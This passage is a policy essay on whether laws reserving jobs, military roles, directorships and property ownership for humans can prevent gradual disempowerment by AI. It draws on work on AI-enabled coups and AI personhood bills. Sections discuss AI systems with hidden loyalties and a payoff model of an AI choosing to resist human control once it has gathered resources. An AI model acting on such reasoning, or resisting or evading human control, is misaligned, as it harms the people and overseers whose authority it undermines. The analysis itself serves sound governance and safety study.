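Elsewhere, defenders of reservations can reply that people sometimes need a rule to get what they themselves want. Campa's point about employers is an example. Replacing workers makes sense for each firm, but if every firm does it, they lose their customers, who are the same people. Suppose a town has ten firms. Automating saves a firm 5 but costs each of the ten, itself included, 1 in lost sales. A firm that automates is 4 better off whatever the others do, so all ten automate, and each ends up 5 worse off than if none had:

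5 − (10 × 1) = −5

Each of these firms would vote for a rule against automating, though none would hold back on its own. Such a rule doesn't impose anyone's view of the good life, because it serves aims the firms already have. The same reasoning applies to the firms that stop training beginners. It may also apply to a village where most people want a human doctor but too few visit her for routine problems to keep her practice open.

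The reply has two limits. First, it shows that some collective measure would help, but a milder one than exclusion would often be enough. A basic income would restore the ten firms' sales, and a subsidy could keep the village doctor. Second, it assumes that people share the aim. If ten villagers out of a hundred would rather see the machine, an exclusion rule overrides their preference, while a tax-funded doctor costs them a little money but leaves them the choice. The right to a human that most people in the Johns Hopkins survey wanted also leaves people the choice, so it mostly avoids the liberal objection, provided enough people use it to keep the staff in practice.

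## Whether human-only rules can prevent gradual disempowerment

Another reason to keep some work human is political. If institutions listen to people partly because they need them, a law that keeps people necessary might also keep institutions answerable to them. This reason would hold even if AI never made mistakes, because institutions would then need people less and people would have even less influence over them.

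### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their own institutions without any AI system rebelling and without a sudden jump in what AI can do. In outline, the argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
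2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Competition pushes every company and government to make the switch, and those that refuse lose ground to those that don't.
5. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
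6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps for good.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because companies need workers. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could pass on among themselves would not need human followers to survive.

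Existing law gives some support to the fourth step. Employers who replace people with software avoid minimum wages and many safety rules, in addition to getting the tax advantage that Gates objects to. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so employers find fewer skilled applicants and have another reason to automate.

A basic income shows how the fifth step could work. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen enough to live on. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by relying more on the state, whose own incentives can make it less responsive to its citizens.

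The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the evidence for that step is mixed. Enslaved people in the American South did work that their owners could not do without, yet they had almost no say in how they were governed. Being needed helps people only if they are free to stop working. Pensioners seem to be the opposite case, since most do no paid work but politicians still court them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in countries that still need their children's work and taxes. Every government so far has needed at least some of its people, so the claim about how a government would act if it needed none of them is an extrapolation.

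*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If it remained effective, a law that kept machines out of certain jobs would be one such interruption.

### Remedies and their limits

Several remedies that Kulveit and colleagues list are human-only rules. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may do on its own in particular fields, and restrict AI's ownership of assets and participation in markets. They could also tax revenue from AI and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

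Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these measures would be enough. Each requires giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more a company gains by evading the rule. If only some countries adopted the rules, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

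Temporary human-only rules could allow time for other remedies that "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes, such as faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individual people. But the term "critical decisions" is vague, and if a government reserved the wrong activities for humans, millions of people could keep working and still lose their power.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

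Oil-rich states are the nearest thing to a precedent. Economists speak of a resource curse when a government lives on oil or minerals and neglects its people because it does not need to tax their work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that advanced AI will have the same effect on powerful actors generally. Companies would stop hiring beginners and then lay off more senior staff, and neither companies nor governments would have much reason to invest in ordinary people.

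*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers there have shared a good deal of the oil money with citizens but given them little power over the government. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better example of disempowerment than of poverty. It shows that a government may look after people it doesn't need, though they have little recourse if it stops.

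Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. It already had a strong parliament, independent courts and powerful unions, which suggests that institutions can survive a new source of revenue if people build them first. But Norway kept taxing its workers heavily, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government doesn't need its workers.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

The case for reserving some government jobs is more direct. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and produce for them. Anyone who wants to seize power today has to persuade soldiers to help, or at least to stand aside. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

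Human soldiers do not always refuse, and a ruler can replace one general who does, so refusal is a check on the ruler only when many people refuse at once. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. China's leaders replaced him and the army went in.

AI could remove this check by giving a ruler an army that obeys one person. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A country could therefore keep 95% of its soldiers human and still be vulnerable if the rest were AIs commanded by one person. After the coup, the new ruler could replace the human supporters who had made it possible.

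Few of Forethought's remedies reserve anything for humans. It wants developers to build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. These measures would give machines something like a soldier's capacity to refuse, while sacrificing less military capability than keeping human soldiers would. They depend on detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems, which Forethought expects to become very difficult. Human soldiers can also have hidden loyalties, but a plotter has to recruit them one by one, and any of them may reveal the plot.

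Reserving soldiers' jobs for humans would not prevent every way of seizing power. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. A small group that could shut down the power grid or the banks would not need an army for that part of a coup.

### Two countries

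These cases suggest that reserved work gives people leverage over a government only if the government would quickly lose something it needs if they stopped working, and could not replace them in time. Two imaginary countries, each with ten million working-age adults, show how little this leverage depends on the number of reserved jobs. In both, AI could do every job, and does every job that the law doesn't reserve for humans.

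| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| What the law reserves | 40% of jobs, all in care, sport and art | The jobs of judges, soldiers, tax officials and company directors, and the ownership of companies |
| People in reserved jobs | 4 million | 300,000 |
| Who collects the taxes | AI systems | Human officials |
| Who enforces the government's orders | AI systems | Human soldiers and judges |
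| Who suffers first in a strike | Patients, children and audiences | The government |

Country A reserves as much work as Gates could imagine any country reserving. Its people have colleagues, wages and a sense of purpose. Suppose its government cancels an election and all four million reserved workers go on strike. Today a strike by nursery staff keeps parents at home, which hurts their employers and soon reduces tax revenue. In Country A, most of those parents either have no job or are on strike themselves. The AI-run factories keep producing, the automated tax office keeps collecting, and machines clear the streets. The strike mainly hurts the people the strikers look after. Ministers may give way out of shame, or because their own mothers are in care homes, but they can wait for the strike to end.

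If Country B's government cancels an election, it needs judges to uphold the decision, soldiers to disperse the crowds, directors to hand over their companies' taxes and officials to collect them. If many people in any one of these groups refused, the government would be in serious trouble within weeks. Country B's 300,000 jobs therefore give workers more leverage over the government than Country A's four million do. But the other 9.7 million people in Country B live on dividends or benefits and have to hope that the 300,000 will take their side.

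Unlike the other rules, the ownership rule reserves a right for humans without requiring them to do any work. It keeps profits and the power to dismiss directors in human hands, but if a thousand families own everything, the government needs only their goodwill. Country B would also have to distribute shares widely to give more people leverage over the government.

Country A's rules may do more for culture. Artists in its reserved jobs could influence what people believe and value if people see their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work with modern tools but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. Reserving painters' jobs would not stop AI systems from choosing what everyone reads and watches, but reserving the jobs of the editors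 who make those choices might.

A country could adopt both sets of rules, since they serve different purposes, but the second condition is hard to meet by law alone in either case. If the tax office already owns an AI system that can do its officials' work, a strike gives them leverage only until the government issues an emergency decree allowing the system's use. A rule meant to preserve leverage would therefore have to stop the government from acquiring the replacement, not only from using it. That is plausible for armed robots, which someone has to build and store, but much less so for tax software, because a general-purpose AI system could do the job without special preparation.

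### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

The existing laws closest to Country B's deny AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Corporations have it, so they can own property and sign contracts. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 American states have introduced such bills since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them.

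Idaho's 2022 law had more to do with nature than with software. According to Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights and a brothel staffed by robots. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", a word that arguably includes people. A week later, she replaced it with a version that says "nonhuman animals" and preserves the status of corporations.

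Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies with rule-making or judicial powers from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has sued to overturn the law, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that it is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee's law of April 2026 excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. Liebman does not count North Dakota's law as a ban, because the legislature amended it into a general definition of "person".

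Some bill sponsors had concerns similar to those of Kulveit and colleagues. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office. In Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), Ohio bill sponsor Thaddeus Claggett says he wants courts to be able to find the human responsible for a harm rather than "some machine that somebody hid behind".

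Claggett's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, is much closer to a law for preserving human control than the four that passed. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. Any such appointment would be void, so the state could enforce this ban by refusing to recognise the appointment. A Missouri bill has nearly the same provisions, according to the Missouri House of Representatives. Ohio's bill had its third committee hearing in November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* listed no later one as of July 2026.

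AI Frontiers points out that the enacted laws do not address whether AI agents can run a corporation. In Utah, an AI system cannot own a warehouse, but the personhood law doesn't stop a company that owns one from letting the system make every decision about it. Ohio would require a human director, but that person might sign whatever the system proposed.

The Ohio bill's property rule has a different weakness. It assigns everything an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Three different parties may fill these roles, and one of them will often be a large AI company. The rule would therefore prevent AI systems from owning wealth but could still concentrate it among very few people.

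In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call AI personhood "both unjustified and disastrous", and they discuss machine-run corporations as part of their case against it. Their recommendations include control by natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. To apply this, a regulator would have to trace a company's ownership through any parent companies and trusts to people who could actually dismiss the management.

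### Whether the rules would last

All these rules depend on the political power they are meant to protect. If a legislature no longer needs its voters, it can repeal the laws that were meant to keep them necessary. A later government could change even a law passed early, though a constitutional amendment would make that slower.

Country B's reservations are partly protected from repeal, because its government would have to get an order past the judges and disarm the soldiers before it could replace the soldiers. Country A's government could abolish the carers' protection without the carers' cooperation. A reservation is therefore more likely to last if it covers the people who could enforce it.

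A human-only rule could still weaken through exceptions. A general might ask for automated guards at one remote depot, then at all depots, then in the capital. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of armed forces may shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the decline in human control, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex legislation has become. A legislature could set a limit in advance, such as a cap on the share of military force that can operate without human crews, and require a public vote to exceed it.

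Measuring human participation helps only if it declines gradually. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model with two possible outcomes. In one, companies mix people and machines and gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. In the other, each company is either all-human or all-machine, and the all-human companies can disappear suddenly once machine production becomes cheaper. An official tracking the number of all-human companies might see no warning before the collapse.

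*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it. On this view, a country that let AI run its tax office could limit the danger by keeping enough trained officials and working procedures to take the office back. This would cost less than having people do all the work, but the country would need to rehearse the handover regularly to know it was still possible.

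### Competition from countries without the rules

Work moves to countries where a rule does not apply, and power can too. If a country's human-only rules reduced its growth by half a percentage point a year, a rival whose economy started at the same size would have one about 16% larger after 30 years. If they reduced growth by three points, the rival's economy would be about 2.4 times as large, and its army would probably be stronger too.

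This seems to favour Country B, which reserves far fewer jobs, although even a few reserved jobs can delay a great deal of work. If a human director has to approve every major contract, an AI-run company that could sign a thousand a day may have to wait for one person to read them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage for this reason. Country B could reduce the delay by reserving a few powers that are needed only occasionally, such as dismissing the management, selling the company or stopping the system, so that directors keep a veto without approving every contract.

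Armed forces are harder to reserve for humans, because a country that loses a war may also lose its human-only rules. A country could let machines fight abroad but require human soldiers for any use of force at home. This would preserve much of the protection against a coup, though a government with thousands of armed robots at the border could order them back to use against its own people. Governments could also limit such weapons by treaty. The American and Chinese presidents have informally agreed to keep nuclear launches under human control. Each government would have to trust the others or inspect them, and inspection would be harder than for nuclear weapons because automated weapons are easier to hide than missile silos.

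### Humans who depend on AI advice

A soldier, judge or director may keep the job but let AI do the thinking, much as doctors relied on software when they approved insurance denials in seconds. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants will compete with unaided people before fully autonomous systems do. If those teams win on efficiency but their output no longer reflects their human members' values, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

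Dependence on AI advice weakens some kinds of human control more than others. A director who cannot follow the company's accounts without AI is a poor check on its strategy, but a soldier who relies on AI to read a map can still recognise an order to fire on a crowd and refuse it. The leverage in Country B comes mainly from rare refusals like the soldier's, which take courage more than expertise.

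But an AI system that soldiers and judges trust every day could persuade them that a crowd is armed, or that an election was fraudulent and the government is right to cancel it. They would need at least one source of information that the government does not control. Buying AI from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends, would help, and so would a free press and officers who talk to their families.

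### A privileged class

If 300,000 people hold the only jobs that matter, they may come to act in their own interest. Soldiers could demand higher pay in return for their loyalty, and judges could pass their posts to their children. The government would need to please only this group, much as some rulers now keep power by paying the army well. Country B would then have protected only a small elite from disempowerment.

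Rotation could spread the leverage. If each person held a post for two years, 150,000 posts would open each year. Over a 40-year working life, six million people would serve, or 60% of the working population, if nobody served twice, compared with 300,000 if people kept the posts for their whole careers. Soldiers and jurors can rotate fairly easily, because conscript armies and juries already work this way. Judges and company directors need years of experience, so rotating them quickly would make them even more dependent on AI advice.

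Random selection would also make the group's loyalty harder to buy. A government can pay professional soldiers well for decades, but it has less influence over conscripts who will be civilians again next year and whose parents may be among the protesters.

### Property and transfers instead of necessary work

Some people would reject human-only rules altogether, because property rights and public payments already protect many people who do no necessary work. Children, pensioners and rich heirs live reasonably well in most wealthy countries. If everyone owned shares in AI companies or received a guaranteed income, they could live as heirs do. They would need courts to enforce their rights, but they would not have to hold a job reserved for humans, such as guarding a depot or sitting on a board, to qualify for them.

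Giving people a right to dividends is cheaper than reserving activities for humans, and it leaves people free to do what they like. It also addresses the concern that owners will lose interest in democracy, since millions of shareholders would share an interest in a government that respects property. The weakness is that the right is worth something only while the courts enforce it, and the people who control the courts and the police may decide to keep the money.

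Owners can also lose influence without anyone stealing their property. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs. The same could happen to people who share an economy with AI systems that own property. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and AI systems with 10%. People spend much of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the AI systems reinvest nearly all of theirs, so their wealth grows by 15%. After 25 years, people are more than three times as rich, but they own only 48% of the total.

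Most people would probably not complain about a relative decline if their living standards held up, and whether they should is a matter of values. Kulveit and colleagues consider such a decline an enormous loss even then, because people could no longer decide what the economy is for. AI-run businesses might also outbid people for land and energy. A ban on AI ownership addresses both problems because humans would still formally own everything. It therefore works better as a complement to transfers and widely held shares than as an alternative to them.

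### Legal rights for AI

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue nearly the opposite about ownership, that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could make people safer. They reason that an AI system with its own goals has little reason to obey the law unless it has assets to lose, and that it could use those assets to pay damages. According to AI Frontiers, the system need not be conscious for this to work, since corporations respond to fines without being conscious.

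Property rights could give AI systems a reason to comply with human control, but only while people remained strong enough to make resistance the worse option, and AI systems that accumulated property could undermine that strength. Suppose an AI system that resists has a 10% chance of gaining resources worth 100 and otherwise gets nothing, so resistance is worth 10 to it on average. If it complies and can own nothing, it gets 0, so it does better to resist. If it can keep earnings worth 20, it does better to comply. But if it invests those earnings and its chance of winning rises to 30%, resistance is worth 30 and it again does better to resist.

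AI Frontiers accepts that legal rights might help AI systems gather wealth and power, and that a company could create huge numbers of digital "persons" and have them vote. But it favors narrow bans, such as on AI voting or access to the stock market, over a ban on every kind of legal status. It also notes that a sufficiently powerful AI system might accumulate resources without any rights, which is a good reason not to rely only on laws against AI personhood. Still, a system that cannot legally hold a bank account would have to find a human accomplice or break the law.

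Human-only rules might also be unjust to AI systems, if those systems have interests. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If an AI system did have such experience, a law that treated it purely as property could permit serious cruelty.

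This concern counts against some exclusions much more than others. Children cannot vote or sit on company boards, but the law protects them from cruelty, and animals have similar protection without being legal persons. A state could likewise forbid people to mistreat AI systems while keeping those systems out of the army, the courts and the boardroom. Ohio's bill would make this harder by declaring all AI systems "nonsentient", although human control can be justified without that claim. Long-term exclusion from politics would still be hard to justify to an AI system with an adult's understanding and interests. One way to avoid the conflict is not to build such systems, and Liebman notes that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that could produce them.

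The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws expires or provides for a scientific review, and suggests that Oklahoma could have made its bill lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. An expiry date is sensible for a statement about consciousness, because the science may change. It is risky for a rule that keeps AI out of public office, because the rule would come up for renewal after ten more years of progress in AI, when people might have less power to insist on keeping it.
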